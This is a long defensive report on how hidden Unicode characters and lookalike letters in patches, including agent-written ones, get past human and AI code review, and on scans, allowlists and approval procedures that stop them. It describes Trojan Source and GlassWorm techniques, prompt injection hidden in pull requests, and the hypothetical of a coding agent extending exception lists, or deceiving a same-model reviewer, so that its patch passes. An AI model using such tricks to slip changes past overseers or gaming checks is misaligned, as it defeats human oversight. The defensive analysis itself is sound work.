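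A reasonable guess is that a single reviewer who reads a short, faithfully displayed patch, with no reason to be suspicious, has a one in five chance of finding a security flaw that isn't a textbook example. Explicitly asking the reviewer to look for security problems might raise the chance to about one in two. These guesses are based on two experiments and four flaws, and the real chance could be much lower if the patch is large or the flaw is well chosen. If the screen reveals only half of the relevant manipulations, the unsuspecting reviewer's chance falls from one in five to one in ten.

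### What review does besides catching flaws

Catching security flaws is only one purpose of code review. Agarwal and colleagues list several others: spreading knowledge of the code, helping new members learn how a project works, keeping the team aware of what is changing, and giving someone authority over what goes in. A team that stopped reviewing because reviewers miss most security flaws would lose these benefits and would also miss the one in five flaws that reviewers do catch.

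These benefits may matter even more when an agent writes the code, because otherwise there may be no person who understands it. They are also harder to get. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, more developers described understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding than described any other supervision task that way. A reviewer who approves code without understanding it provides neither the security check nor the shared knowledge.

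Review may also improve patches before anyone reads them. People who expect a colleague to look at their work have a reason to tidy it first, and careless contributors may not bother to submit anything. This is plausible when people write the code, but an agent has no reputation to protect in the same sense. Review can improve an agent's patch in this way only if the person submitting it expects the reviewer to notice carelessness. If reviewers comment less and approve more as they get used to agents, as Yu and colleagues found, submitters will eventually learn to expect less scrutiny.

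Deterrence is a weaker argument for review against attackers, who know that someone will read the patch and prepare for it, but it still has some value. The GlassWorm attackers often avoided review by overwriting a project's history, though they may have done so only because it was quicker. A project that forbids overwriting its history at least forces an attacker to submit a change that a person can reject.

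## Scanning the characters before anyone reads the patch

A program that compares code points can tell a Cyrillic o from a Latin one in a patch of any length, no matter how tired the reviewer is or how convincing the agent's explanation sounds. This makes hidden characters much easier to guard against than the ordinary flaws that most reviewers miss, as long as someone has decided which characters to disallow in the project.

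The difficult part of scanning is deciding which characters to permit. A rule that permits only plain English letters, digits and symbols would stop every example in the *Trojan Source* paper, but it would also stop a Persian programmer from writing a comment in Persian. A looser rule would permit the comment but let some attacks through.

### From the stored file to a decision

An automated check runs on every patch and can block it before merging. It works on the stored file, so fonts and display order don't affect it. A thorough check goes through these steps:

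1. Decode the file's bytes into code points.
2. Reject the file if any of the bytes are not valid text.
3. Compare each character with the project's rule about which characters it accepts.
4. Test whether each bidirectional control character that opens a stretch of reordered text has a partner that closes it.
5. Compare the names in the code to find different names that look alike.
6. Block the patch, or show a reviewer the position and code point of each suspicious character.

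A check that decodes a file differently from the compiler examines the wrong text. The reordering that Boucher and Anderson demonstrated also works in other text standards, so a search for a control character's UTF-8 bytes could miss it in a file in another encoding. The simplest policy is to accept only UTF-8 and reject any file that contains invalid sequences or declares a different encoding.

The fourth step relies on how the control characters work. Seven of the twelve open a stretch of text with its own direction, and two close one. In a typical *Trojan Source* attack, a comment or string contains an opening character with no partner, so its effect continues into the code that follows. Boucher and Anderson argue that if every opening character has its partner inside the same comment or string, nobody can use them to distort the code outside it. Unlike a total ban, this rule lets people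 use the characters in Hebrew or Arabic comments.

The other three control characters are single marks that don't open or close anything, so this test ignores them. Leroy and Davis give an example of a C++ program that appears to print "encountered 0 errors" when there are none and "encountered errors" otherwise. It does the reverse because a string that looks empty contains a right-to-left mark.

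Leroy and Davis propose a different remedy, a program that rewrites each file so that it displays in the right order even in a plain text viewer. It removes stray direction marks, adds missing ones, closes any open controls in comments, and reports an error if it can't fix a line. A project could require this conversion for every patch, as many already require standard formatting. The conversion should also correct lines like the Ada loop over the Hebrew alphabet, which contains no control characters. But it works only in languages that allow direction marks between tokens, and Python doesn't.

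Finally, the program should report exactly what it found. A good example in the source code of Cargo, Rust's build tool, is a message that points to the affected comment, identifies the problem as an invisible control character, and spells out that character in visible form. Blocking the patch is safer than only displaying a message, since nobody has measured how often reviewers act on such warnings.

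### Working out whether two names look alike

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) defines a way for programs to test whether two names look alike from their characters alone. The method converts each name to a "skeleton" by replacing each character with its prototype, a single character that represents a group of lookalikes. Two different names are confusable if they have the same skeleton.

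One of the Unicode Consortium's examples is the English word "scope" and an imitation made entirely of Cyrillic letters.

| Step | "scope" in Latin letters | "scope" in Cyrillic letters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate any accents from their letters | No change | No change |
| Remove invisible characters that software may ignore | No change | No change |
| Replace each character with its prototype | The letters stay the same | The five Cyrillic letters become Latin s, c, o, p and e |
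| Separate any accents again | No change | No change |
| Skeleton | scope | scope |

The stored names share no code points, but their skeletons are identical, so the check reports them. The skeleton is a rough, font-independent substitute for *r*(*s*), the picture on the screen.

A prototype can contain more than one letter, so names of different lengths can match. For example, the joined letter œ becomes o followed by e. If a name contains Hebrew or Arabic letters, the full method first puts the name's characters into display order and mirrors any brackets. Leroy and Davis note that Rust's compiler skips this step and would therefore miss a pair of names in which a Hebrew letter changes where a digit appears.

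The method also produces matches that wouldn't fool many people. The digit 1 has the small letter l as its prototype, so "total" would match a version that ends in a 1, even though many programming fonts make the difference obvious. Leroy and Davis suggest that an editor could avoid such warnings by using data about its own font. The Consortium admits that the test can also be "overly inclusive" because it treats two characters as lookalikes whenever both resemble a third. A more precise measure of resemblance would need better data and much more computation.

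A team that adopts a ready-made tool should check which edition of the method the tool follows. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2021) defines the method without a step for removing ignorable characters, so a tool built to that definition could treat two names as unrelated when they differ only by an invisible character.

Comparing each name with the others in the project is more useful than checking it on its own. A search for names that mix alphabets would catch the "total" with one Cyrillic letter but miss the imitation "scope", which is entirely Cyrillic. The Consortium warns that flagging every name with a possible imitation in another alphabet would flag many legitimate words in both Latin and Cyrillic, because the two alphabets share so many shapes.

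### How far to search for the other name

Leroy and Davis describe a small C project in which one file defines two functions with Cyrillic names that look like the standard functions "isspace" and "exp". A tool that compares names only within each file misses the clash with the real "isspace" in the other file. Comparing names across the project catches the clash but also flags harmless pairs of temporary variables in unrelated places. The most precise tools, which are also the hardest to build, track which names are visible at each point in the program, including names from outside libraries.

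Comparing names across a whole package, as Rust's compiler does, is probably enough for most projects, because a name from a library normally appears in the project's own code when someone uses it. But a check on an agent's patch has to cover the unchanged files too, since the imitated name may be in one of them.

In a project that uses two alphabets, many legitimate names mix them, such as "HTTP" followed by the Russian word for "request". Leroy and Davis recommend splitting names at capital letters and underscores, then checking each part. In this example, both parts pass. The Russian word for "string" with a Latin "a" at the end fails, because it mixes alphabets but looks entirely Russian. A Greek delta followed by a Latin "t" also mixes alphabets, but it passes because neither letter has a lookalike in the other's alphabet.

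Some deceptive names have no lookalike elsewhere in the code, so comparing names doesn't catch them. In Certitude's JavaScript example, a click letter that looks like an exclamation mark creates a new variable with such a name. The Consortium also publishes a list of characters it recommends keeping out of names, and Leroy and Davis give this click letter as a reason to use the list. Rust's compiler warns when a name contains a character that is not on the approved list.

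All these methods apply only to names. The curl team missed a lookalike letter in a web address, which a program stores as a string, and GlassWorm's invisible text was in a string too. To find either, a check has to examine every character in the file.

### Allowlists and blocklists

An allowlist permits only the characters someone has listed, so it can reject a character that nobody on the project has heard of. A blocklist would permit that character because it rejects only listed ones.

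After the failed review, curl chose an allowlist. An automated job now scans every file in the project and validates each UTF-8 sequence. The team permits a small set of non-ASCII characters and exempts specific files. Everywhere else, a single non-ASCII character makes the check fail. To prepare, the team replaced non-ASCII characters in the project's test files with escape sequences, which spell out a character's code in plain letters and digits. Some of the characters were there by mistake.

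This was easy for curl because nearly all its files were already plain ASCII. The check would reject an Armenian letter that resembles a g, or a variation selector that can carry hidden text, because neither is on the list of allowed characters. It doesn't need a specific rule for either one.

A blocklist can fail if it is incomplete. Solidity's developers recognised the danger of control characters and blocked some of them early on, but they left out the bidirectional isolates, which were enough for an attack.

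Rust's blocklist is longer but also incomplete. The Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021) lists nine control characters that the compiler rejects. On the day it appeared, Jakub Wilk asked on a security mailing list whether Rust had left out the other bidirectional control characters on purpose. One of the missing characters is the right-to-left mark. Leroy and Davis use it in their Rust example of a shift that appears to go the wrong way, so the new check would not have caught that example.

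| Check | Lookalike letter in a name | Lookalike letter in a web address | Unclosed control character | Right-to-left mark | GlassWorm's variation selectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of ASCII characters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blocklist of Rust's nine characters | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Test for unclosed controls | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Comparison of names | If the other name is in the project | No | No | No | No |

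An ASCII allowlist does best here because it rejects every non-ASCII character, including many harmless ones. It is much less useful when a project needs a second alphabet. If a team writes its comments in Russian, the list has to include the Cyrillic o, and a simple check will then also accept that letter in the name "total". The team could allow Cyrillic only in comments, or also compare names for lookalikes.

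Exceptions need the same care as code. Anything can go into an exempt file, and a patch that exempts another file or character weakens every later check. A coding agent that has to make a patch pass could well extend the list of exceptions because that is the quickest solution. The project can prevent this by using the list from its main branch instead of the patch's version and by requiring separate approval for any change to the list.

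### The cost to people who write other languages

Programmers who use Hebrew or Arabic can see code displayed incorrectly even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Leroy and Davis show a line of C# that prints an error message. When the message and a variable name are translated into Hebrew, an ordinary text viewer splits the message and displays the arguments in the wrong order. Control characters can fix this kind of problem, so Leroy and Davis oppose banning them.

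Boucher and Anderson say the simplest defence is to ban the characters. They think this may be enough in most settings, because a program that needs the characters in its output can use escape sequences. The Rust group gives the same advice, and its compiler's error messages suggest the right sequences. Dart has a similar diagnostic, *text_direction_code_point_in_literal*.

But escape sequences can also make text misleading. Leroy and Davis use an Arabic sentence that means "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google". If the programmer writes its control characters as escape sequences, the finished program displays the sentence correctly, but in the source code it reads as "Google is a subsidiary of YouTube". The escape sequences show a reviewer who reads only English that the string contains control characters, but they can mislead a reviewer who reads Arabic about what the string means.

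Banning all invisible characters would cause problems in other languages. The Persian word for "update" contains a zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character that keeps two letters from connecting. Without it, the word becomes the name Behrooz. The usual spelling of "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala needs a related character, the zero-width joiner. A better rule depends on where the character appears. Leroy and Davis would accept the non-joiner in the Persian word, where it changes the appearance, and warn about one between the V and the e of "Version", where it has no effect.

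Emoji also rely on variation selectors, and on joiners that combine several emoji into one picture. A legitimate selector comes directly after the character it modifies, so a long run of them has no legitimate use. The GlassWorm file that Endor Labs examined had 6,492 invisible characters in its hidden string. A check that permits one selector after a suitable character but rejects any run of them would allow emoji and still stop that file. A project with no emoji in its code can more safely reject all selectors.

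An even cruder check marks every character that resembles an English one. Leroy and Davis consider the number of false positives unacceptable for people who write in other alphabets, who would have to turn the check off. These people are also the most likely to type a lookalike letter by accident, as the programmer with the Russian keyboard did, so they would lose a check that could help them.

### A search of a billion commits

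Before publishing their attack, Boucher and Anderson wanted to know whether anyone was already using it. GitHub helped by searching for unclosed bidirectional control characters in comments and strings, covering all public commits from January to mid-October 2021 that contained source code other than markup. The search flagged 7,444 commits out of more than a billion, and these led to 2,096 different files that were still public in October.

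The researchers classed 98.8% of the results as false positives. These included control characters at the start of file paths, badly formed strings in right-to-left languages, and matches in templates for translated messages.

The 98.8% figure is the share of alarms that were false, so it doesn't mean that the check would raise constant false alarms. The share of harmless commits that set off an alarm is about 7 per million (7,444 divided by a billion). At that rate, a typical project with 10,000 commits a year would expect one alarm roughly every 13 years. The 110 million pull requests that GitHub received in September 2026 would produce only about 800 alarms, if each pull request counted as one commit.

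The two percentages are so far apart because the attack was extremely rare. When almost nobody is attacking, nearly all the alarms from even a very accurate check will be false.

Boucher and Anderson also deny that their result implies a high false positive rate in practice. They suspect that most of the false alarms came from programming tools that insert control characters incorrectly to force a text direction, and they expect the makers of those tools to add the missing closing characters as defences spread. This is plausible, but they don't report how many results came from such tools. An average is also a poor guide to a particular project, because a team that writes in Arabic could get several alarms a week while thousands of English-only projects get none.

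The paper doesn't specify whether the remaining 1.2% is a share of commits, which would make it about 89 results, or of files, which would make it about 25. Not all of these were attacks. They included a security tool for blockchain contracts that used the trick in an example of what it detects, JavaScript deliberately made hard to read, and programs for disguising a file's type. In two cases, people who had received the researchers' confidential warning were trying out the technique in public. The paper describes no confirmed attempt to slip malicious code past a reviewer.

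The Rust project similarly searched every package version published in its registry up to 17 October 2021. It found the nine control characters in five packages, none of them malicious. Both searches ended before the attack became public, so neither shows how many people have tried it since. They also looked only for control characters, so their low false alarm rates don't apply to checks for lookalike letters or invisible text.

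### Who should be responsible for the check

Boucher and Anderson began warning software suppliers on 25 July 2021 and gave them 99 days before publication. Of the nineteen companies and organisations they contacted, nine eventually committed to a patch. Some recipients closed the report immediately because it didn't resemble a familiar kind of flaw. Reports that named a specific product at risk worked best. Eleven of the nineteen had bug bounty programmes, and five of those paid an average of about $2,246.

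Suppliers could reasonably argue that the fault was someone else's. MITRE, which issued the vulnerability's public number, recorded it against the Unicode standard rather than any compiler or editor. Ubuntu's *CVE-2021-42574* (2021) reproduces the entry with the Unicode Consortium's alternative wording, which places the issue "in the nature of international text". The Consortium nevertheless set up an expert group on the problem. The group's first changes to the standard came in September 2022, and its final product was the guidance that Leroy and Davis edited (Unicode Consortium, 2023).

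The compiler developers disagreed about what to do. Rust's security group said the problem was not a flaw in its compiler, but released a version that refused to compile the affected code. The GNU project added a warning to its compiler collection, GCC (*Implement warning for Unicode bidi override characters*). LLVM, the project behind the Clang compiler, put its check in a separate tool because of concerns about speed. The Java team declined to act, saying this was a matter for code editors.

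Those who agree with the Java team argue that compilers should just compile code, because separate checkers already look for suspicious patterns and leaving that work to them keeps compilers fast. Boucher and Anderson reply that compilers already warn about some well-known dangers, such as the C function `gets`, which can write past the end of its storage. A compiler check that is on by default also protects people who have never heard of the problem, while a separate checker helps only those who install and run it.

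Russ Cox, who then led development of the Go language at Google, rejected the compiler solution in *On “Trojan Source” Attacks*, mainly because compilers are only some of the programs that act on text files. Different programs read a project's build instructions, package lists and other settings, and requiring all of them to reject certain characters would be endless work. Most projects use one review tool and a few common editors, so Cox wanted those to make suspicious characters visible.

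On the day of Rust's fix, Cox pointed out that the compiler now rejected the control characters but Cargo apparently still accepted them in `Cargo.toml`, the file that describes a Rust package. This gap remained for more than four years, until Lo (2026), in *Add deny-by-default text_direction_codepoint lints*, added checks for comments and strings in that file around May 2026. Cargo already removed comments when someone published a package, but it left control characters in strings. The documentation for Cargo 1.99.1, dated 13 October 2026, includes the new check.

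The delay supports Cox's argument that closing every gap one program at a time is slow. His preferred solution has also been slow to arrive. In 2023, the large code hosts still didn't warn about lookalike letters in pull requests. A visible warning also helps only if someone looks at the page, and people don't always look at agents' pull requests.

A project can avoid both difficulties by running its own check on every patch. The check can read all the project's text files, whichever program will later use them, and can block a patch that nobody has opened. Boucher and Anderson recommend such scans until compilers add their own checks. Cox's main objection to compiler checks doesn't apply to these scans.

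### What compilers cover in 2026

By 2026 the compilers' defences had changed little and still mostly targeted reordered text. A copy of the Rust compiler's code in Fuchsia, a Google operating system project, still listed the same nine characters in December 2025. Rust's separate checker, Clippy, also looks for invisible characters in strings. Klocwork's *RS.CLIPPY.INVISIBLE_CHARACTERS*, which reproduces Clippy's documentation, mentions the zero-width space and the soft hyphen but not variation selectors, so Clippy may not find GlassWorm's text.

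Rust has warned about lookalike names since it first allowed names to contain non-ASCII letters. Yarbrough's summary for CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities, lists Rust as not affected by the homoglyph attack, which uses such names. But the compiler still builds the program after giving the warning, so a project that relies on the warning needs to make its automated check fail whenever it appears.

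GCC's warning has three settings. According to the manual text in CentOS, a version of Linux, the default covers only control characters that the author has not closed properly, a stricter setting covers all of them, and the third turns the warning off. GCC later relaxed the default after a false alarm in the office program LibreOffice, which builds some of its text in pieces and adds a control character as an escape sequence. On Sourceware, the developers call that warning "overzealous" because editors display such a sequence as ordinary text. GCC now checks escape sequences only if the user asks it to.

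LLVM appears to have kept its check in the separate tool, so a project that uses Clang has to run that tool as well. The Java compiler may yet warn about bidirectional control characters. OpenJDK's request for this, *javac could produce a warning for suspicious uses of bi-directional Unicode control*, was still unresolved in February 2026, with no votes and one person following it.

None of these compiler checks was designed to find GlassWorm's variation selectors. Endor Labs explains that tools built after *Trojan Source* looked for characters that change the display order, while GlassWorm used a class of characters that had received much less attention. The malware was also written mainly in JavaScript and Python, so a better check in Rust or GCC wouldn't have examined it. The Consortium's list of characters to keep out of names includes variation selectors, but it wouldn't have helped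 either, because GlassWorm put them in a string, where the list doesn't apply.

An allowlist like curl's would have rejected the hidden text without any rules specific to GlassWorm, provided the check ran and the infected file was not exempt. Many of the attackers' changes never went through a pull request, so a project also needs to scan its main branch after every change and again before each release.

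## Adding an AI reviewer

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a second AI model that reviews each patch before the merge as a common response to the large number of agent-written patches. Such a reviewer might catch hidden characters that a person can't, because a model, like a character scan, receives the text itself rather than its appearance on a screen.

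That makes it possible for the model to notice a hidden character. There is much less evidence on whether it does notice, and whether it reports what it finds.

### What reaches the model

A language model works on tokens, which are numbered pieces of text (unrelated to the tokens Python splits code into). According to *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), several widely used models get their tokens from software that starts with the UTF-8 bytes of a large body of text and repeatedly merges the pairs that most often occur together. Common words become single tokens, but a character too rare to be merged stays in pieces, so one Hindi letter can take three tokens.

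Two words that look identical to a person can be very different inputs for a model. The word "total" is probably a single token for most models, but with a Cyrillic o it becomes several. *The new DDoS*, by the blogger paultendo, describes tests of such substitutions and gives the example of "assumes", which splits in the same way if its first letter is Cyrillic.

Models have also seen some rare characters in training. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) estimates that single bytes from outside ASCII make up about 0.2% of the tokens that the model Qwen3.8 saw in training. Most come from rare Chinese characters, Korean syllables, emoji, control characters and scripts that its vocabulary doesn't cover. Because the training text is so large, the model has still seen such bytes many millions of times. That may help it recognise an odd character, but it may also have learned that odd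 characters are usually harmless.

Other software can change the text before the model gets it. GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents says that the cloud agent, which writes patches, filters hidden characters out of issues and comments. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* gives HTML comments as an example, so the term "hidden characters" is broader there than in Unicode. GitHub's card describes no such filter for Copilot's code review, so a team that relies on Copilot can't tell from the card whether an invisible character in a patch would reach the reviewing model.

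Filtering is a sensible way to protect an agent from hidden instructions, but in a review it can remove the evidence, because the model approves a cleaned copy and the project merges the original. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* recommends removing zero-width characters before a model reads code, which would have this effect unless something else recorded the removal. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) gives advice better suited to code review, which is to compare the stored text with the cleaned text, log every character that cleaning dropped or replaced, and require approval if a risky one is close to code.

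### Understanding a lookalike without mentioning it

When a model does receive a lookalike letter, it often treats it as the letter it resembles. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models recognise many lookalikes in exam-style questions and restore the original characters, though they fail on some. In paultendo's tests on three documents, including a software licence agreement, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 interpreted every altered text correctly, even with 57% of the characters replaced.

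This behaviour is right for a licence agreement, but in code it repeats the human reviewer's mistake. A model that reads both versions of "total" as the same word will describe a program with one variable, even though its input contains the difference and Python runs a program with two. A reviewer that is good at working out what people meant to write could therefore be worse at this job than one that takes every character literally.

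Models seem to respond even less to invisible characters. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) found that five OpenAI and Anthropic models followed instructions hidden in such characters at most 1.1% of the time without hints or tools, although some could decode them when told how. The low rate of obedience is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the models noticed the characters, because a model that noticed and ignored them would get the same score as one that missed them.

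Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, come closer to measuring what models report. They collected 43 real GitHub issues and pull requests containing hidden instructions for other people's agents, and gave each one to five current models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 pointed out the hidden text in 24 cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 12, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra in three each. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, but this partly reflects refusals, since it gave no answer in 22 of the 43 cases.

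The hidden text in these cases was in HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display. It consisted of ordinary letters that any model can read, and much of it was openly suspicious. Models would probably mention a single strange letter in a long patch less often than they mentioned this text. But these models were doing jobs such as sorting bug reports, and nobody had told them to look for hidden text. They might give many more warnings if asked directly.

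### A test of GPT models on altered code

*What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, from December 2024, did test models on code, but those models are now several generations old. The researchers took 300 JavaScript solutions to programming puzzles, each with a correct description. They altered the code with reordering, invisible characters, backspaces or homoglyphs, at five levels from 20% to 100% of the characters they could alter. They then asked each model to answer only "Yes" or "No" to whether the code matched the description, and always counted "Yes" as correct.

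Every model correctly answered all the questions about unaltered code. The table shows the share of correct answers for altered code, with 1,500 questions per cell.

| Model | Reordering | Invisible characters | Backspaces | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 44% | 55% | 34% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 33% | 58% | 19% | 69% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

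The two older models got worse as the number of altered characters rose. GPT-4o answered "No" almost every time, even at the lowest level of alteration. It may have been confused, or it may have spotted the strange characters and rejected the code because of them. The researchers favour the second explanation and suspect a built-in safeguard, but they acknowledge that a one-word answer can't show why the model gave it.

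"No" was arguably the better answer for a reviewer, since much of the altered code would not have run. The test also had no mismatched descriptions, so a model that always answered "Yes" would have got full marks. At least a fifth of the eligible characters were unusual, while the Cyrillic "total" needs only one. The results are good evidence that unusual characters affected these models, but they are weak evidence of whether any model, then or now, would warn a reviewer about one bad letter.

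### How well AI reviewers find visible flaws

There is more evidence about ordinary flaws, and it is mixed. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, tested the product in public preview on seven collections of deliberately vulnerable code, with hundreds of documented flaws in total. Copilot made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and style, and identified no critical vulnerabilities. It read 878 files of one large C program without commenting.

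Some of these pull requests were too large for any reviewer to handle well. But Copilot also missed an SQL injection flaw in a nine-file test case, where it commented only on spelling. About two thirds of the human reviewers in the experiment by Braz and her colleagues found that kind of flaw. Copilot's reviewer has changed since the preview, and GitHub chooses its mix of models and doesn't let users switch, so the result is mainly a warning against trusting a product because of its label.

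General-purpose models did much better in Blain and Noiseux (2026), *Broken by Default*, when they reviewed their own work. The researchers had models write code for security-sensitive tasks and used a mathematical solver to find flaws it could prove with a specific harmful input. They then asked each model to review the security of flawed programs it had written. The models recognised 70 of the 89 programs as vulnerable. Mistral Large identified all 17 of its own, Llama 3.3 70B 14 of 17, Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 of 18, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13 of 19, and GPT-4o 12 of 18.

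Six conventional security tools together had missed 88 of 90 such flaws, so a model can evidently catch flaws that pattern-matching tools miss. But all 89 programs in the self-review were vulnerable, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. The score doesn't measure how many false alarms a team would face. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company whose tool identified the flaws.

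The study by Shen and colleagues is the most relevant to current practice because it used recent models, patches written by agents, and correct patches for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed 90 patches to Django, a Python framework for building websites. All had passed a benchmark's usual tests, but 55 were wrong. The models could read the project's files and write and run their own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before it answers.

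The reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones, depending on the model and setting. More effort helped all three models, though Opus gained little beyond the medium setting. If one patch in six is wrong, 83% of all patches are correct, compared with 91% of those Opus would accept at high effort.

These figures may understate the reviewers' performance. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a model that later examined the labels judged that the original bug report didn't require the behaviour checked by the stricter test. And in 111 of the 290 cases in which a reviewer accepted a wrong patch, its comments described the defect but dismissed it as unimportant. It's therefore worth reading an AI reviewer's comments as well as its verdict.

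None of these three studies measured how well the models detect hidden characters. The models were looking for mistakes in logic or security that were visible on the screen. Finding those mistakes requires understanding what the program should do, while noticing a Cyrillic letter requires attention to the characters themselves. A model could be excellent at either task and poor at the other, so neither the 70 out of 89 nor the 45% can be used as the detection rate for hidden characters.

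### Whether the reviewer is independent of the author

A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Shen and colleagues' results allow a rough check of this for two AI reviewers. Of the 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. If their misses had been unrelated, about 13 patches would have got past both. Instead 21 did, so using the two together would have stopped only five more wrong patches than Opus alone.

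The overlap may come from shared weaknesses, since both models are from Anthropic and there are reasons to expect related models to share them. Or some patches may have been hard for any reviewer, or not really wrong. Opus accepted 71% of wrong patches when its review drew on a memory of the official repair, compared with 46% otherwise. Patch difficulty could explain that difference too, but if memory is the cause, a second copy of Opus would have the same memories.

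A separate AI review is worth having even from the same model that wrote the code, because reviewing is a different task from writing. In the experiment by Blain and Noiseux, telling models to write secure code reduced the share of vulnerable programs only from about 65% to 61%, yet the same models recognised most of the proven flaws when asked to review their own code. The experiment didn't have models review each other's code, so it doesn't show whether a different model would have caught more.

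A person and a model check for hidden characters more independently than two people do, because only the person relies on what the screen shows. Two copies of one model receive the same tokens and probably share a tendency to mistake a lookalike character for the letter it resembles. If an agent copied a Cyrillic letter into a patch because it read the word as "total", a reviewer built on the same model may well read it as "total" too. A deliberately deceptive agent would be worse, because whatever led one copy to deceive might also be present in the other.

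Text in a patch can also influence the model that reviews it, so the model's approval shouldn't be enough to merge the patch. In its card, GitHub advises customers to use Copilot's reviews to supplement human reviews, not replace them. That advice is somewhat at odds with the optional setting that counts Copilot's approval towards the required number of approvals, and a project that cares about hidden characters has good reason to leave the setting off.

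### Dividing the work with a character scan

The scan is cheaper, but not by enough to matter for most projects. Nakibly and Babo ran a rule-based detector over 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments on one laptop-class machine. It processed about 4,300 a second, so the whole scan took roughly nine hours, with no calls to a model. Their detector looked for HTML comments, but searching for unusual characters is similar work. Shen and colleagues' reviews cost between 0.2 and 12 cents each. At the average price for Opus at medium effort, a project with 10,000 similar patches a year would pay about $950, which is cheap for a review that can also find ordinary mistakes.

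Repeatability is a more important difference. A scan gives the same answer every time for the same file and rules, and the project can see when someone changes the rules. In one of Amro and Alalfi's tests, Copilot made no comments the first time and seven the second. The researchers sometimes changed the wording of the code or gave a direct instruction for the second review, so chance may not be the only reason. By contrast, none of Opus's verdicts changed when Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of its reviews, though with so few repeats, up to about 16% of its verdicts could still be unstable. A supplier can also replace the model behind a product at any time.

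The scan also covers files that the AI reviewer may skip. Copilot's preview skipped several kinds of settings file because it didn't support their formats. A scan can check any file whose text it can decode.

The model is useful mainly for explanation. A simple scan can detect an invisible character but can't determine whether the text needs it. Nakibly and Babo examined the README files, the introductory documents that accompany code, of two million projects and found invisible characters in 1,777 files. Almost all were legitimate, appearing in emoji, Persian and Arabic spelling, or copied and pasted text. A model trained on Persian and Arabic could quickly sort most such cases and explain its reasons to a reviewer who doesn't know those languages.

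An AI reviewer's explanations can be wrong, and GitHub warns that Copilot may describe problems that don't exist. The best explanations include evidence that a person can check. In Shen and colleagues' study, 216 of the 232 rejections included a specific input and its result, or a command that the model had run. A model could provide similar evidence about a suspicious name by running the program and showing that two variables that look identical hold different values.

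The scan should therefore run first, on the stored file, and be able to block the patch. It can then give the model each suspicious character's position and code point in plain letters and digits, so the model can't mistake the character for one it resembles. The model then works out what the character does and whether the project needs it, and reads the visible code for everything a scan can't judge, including clues such as the decoding line in GlassWorm's patches.

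A reviewing model with access to tools could run the scan itself, but the scan should not be optional. At low effort, Opus ran no tests in 23 of its 90 reviews and Sonnet ran none in 34, although both were allowed to run them.

A team can test what its AI reviewer detects by repeating the curl experiment on it. The team puts a harmless lookalike letter into a practice patch, submits it several times along with clean patches, and counts how often the reviewer mentions the letter. The result applies only to that product as currently set up, so the team should repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

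## Making an approval count for the code that runs

A project that scans every patch, runs an AI reviewer and asks two people to approve has four chances to stop a hidden change. These checks give less protection if they tend to fail together. The approval also has to apply to the code that runs, and default settings often don't ensure that.

### How much a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. For example, two hypothetical reviewers who each notice half of the visible flaws would together catch 75% of them only if their misses were unrelated.

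Reviewers' misses are probably related, because some flaws are harder for everyone to catch. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 90% of the easy half of flaws and 10% of the hard half. Each catches half overall, but together they catch 59%, compared with 75% if their misses were unrelated.

Neither reviewer catches a manipulation that leaves no trace on the screen. Some do leave one, such as GlassWorm's decoding line, and a scan can catch others. Let *s* be the share of hidden manipulations that the scan stops, *q* the share that leave a visible trace, *d* the chance that a reviewer acts on a trace, and *n* the number of reviewers. If all of these are unrelated, the share of hidden manipulations caught is

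1 − (1 − *s*) × (1 − *q* × (1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ)).

With *d* at one half, the formula gives these results:

| Checks | No visible traces | A trace in one case in five | A trace in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Two reviewers | 0% | 15% | 75% |
| Scan that stops 50%, one reviewer | 50% | 55% | 75% |
| Scan that stops 50%, two reviewers | 50% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Scan that stops 99%, one reviewer | 99% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
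| Scan that stops 99%, two reviewers | 99% | 99.15% | 99.75% |

The second reviewer adds at most a quarter of a percentage point when the scan before them stops 99% of manipulations, but can add 12.5 points when the scan stops half.

The 99% figure is the least certain one here. An attacker who finds one character that the scan misses can use it in every attempt, and because open-source projects usually publish their checks, the attacker can test characters in private first. A blocklist that stops 99% of known tricks may therefore never stop this attacker. A strict allowlist works much better, because the attacker would have to find an exempt file or a way to avoid the check.

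An attacker who can't get hidden characters past the scan can also write an ordinary underhanded flaw instead. The scan doesn't help against that, so the reviewers are back to 50% or 75% at best.

### Tying the approval to one version

A project can connect what people approve to what it releases in five steps:

1. Scan the stored files before anyone reviews them.
2. Show the reviewer every flagged character as a code point.
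3. Record the approval for one exact version, identified by its hash.
4. Cancel the approval if the patch changes.
5. Build the release from the approved version.

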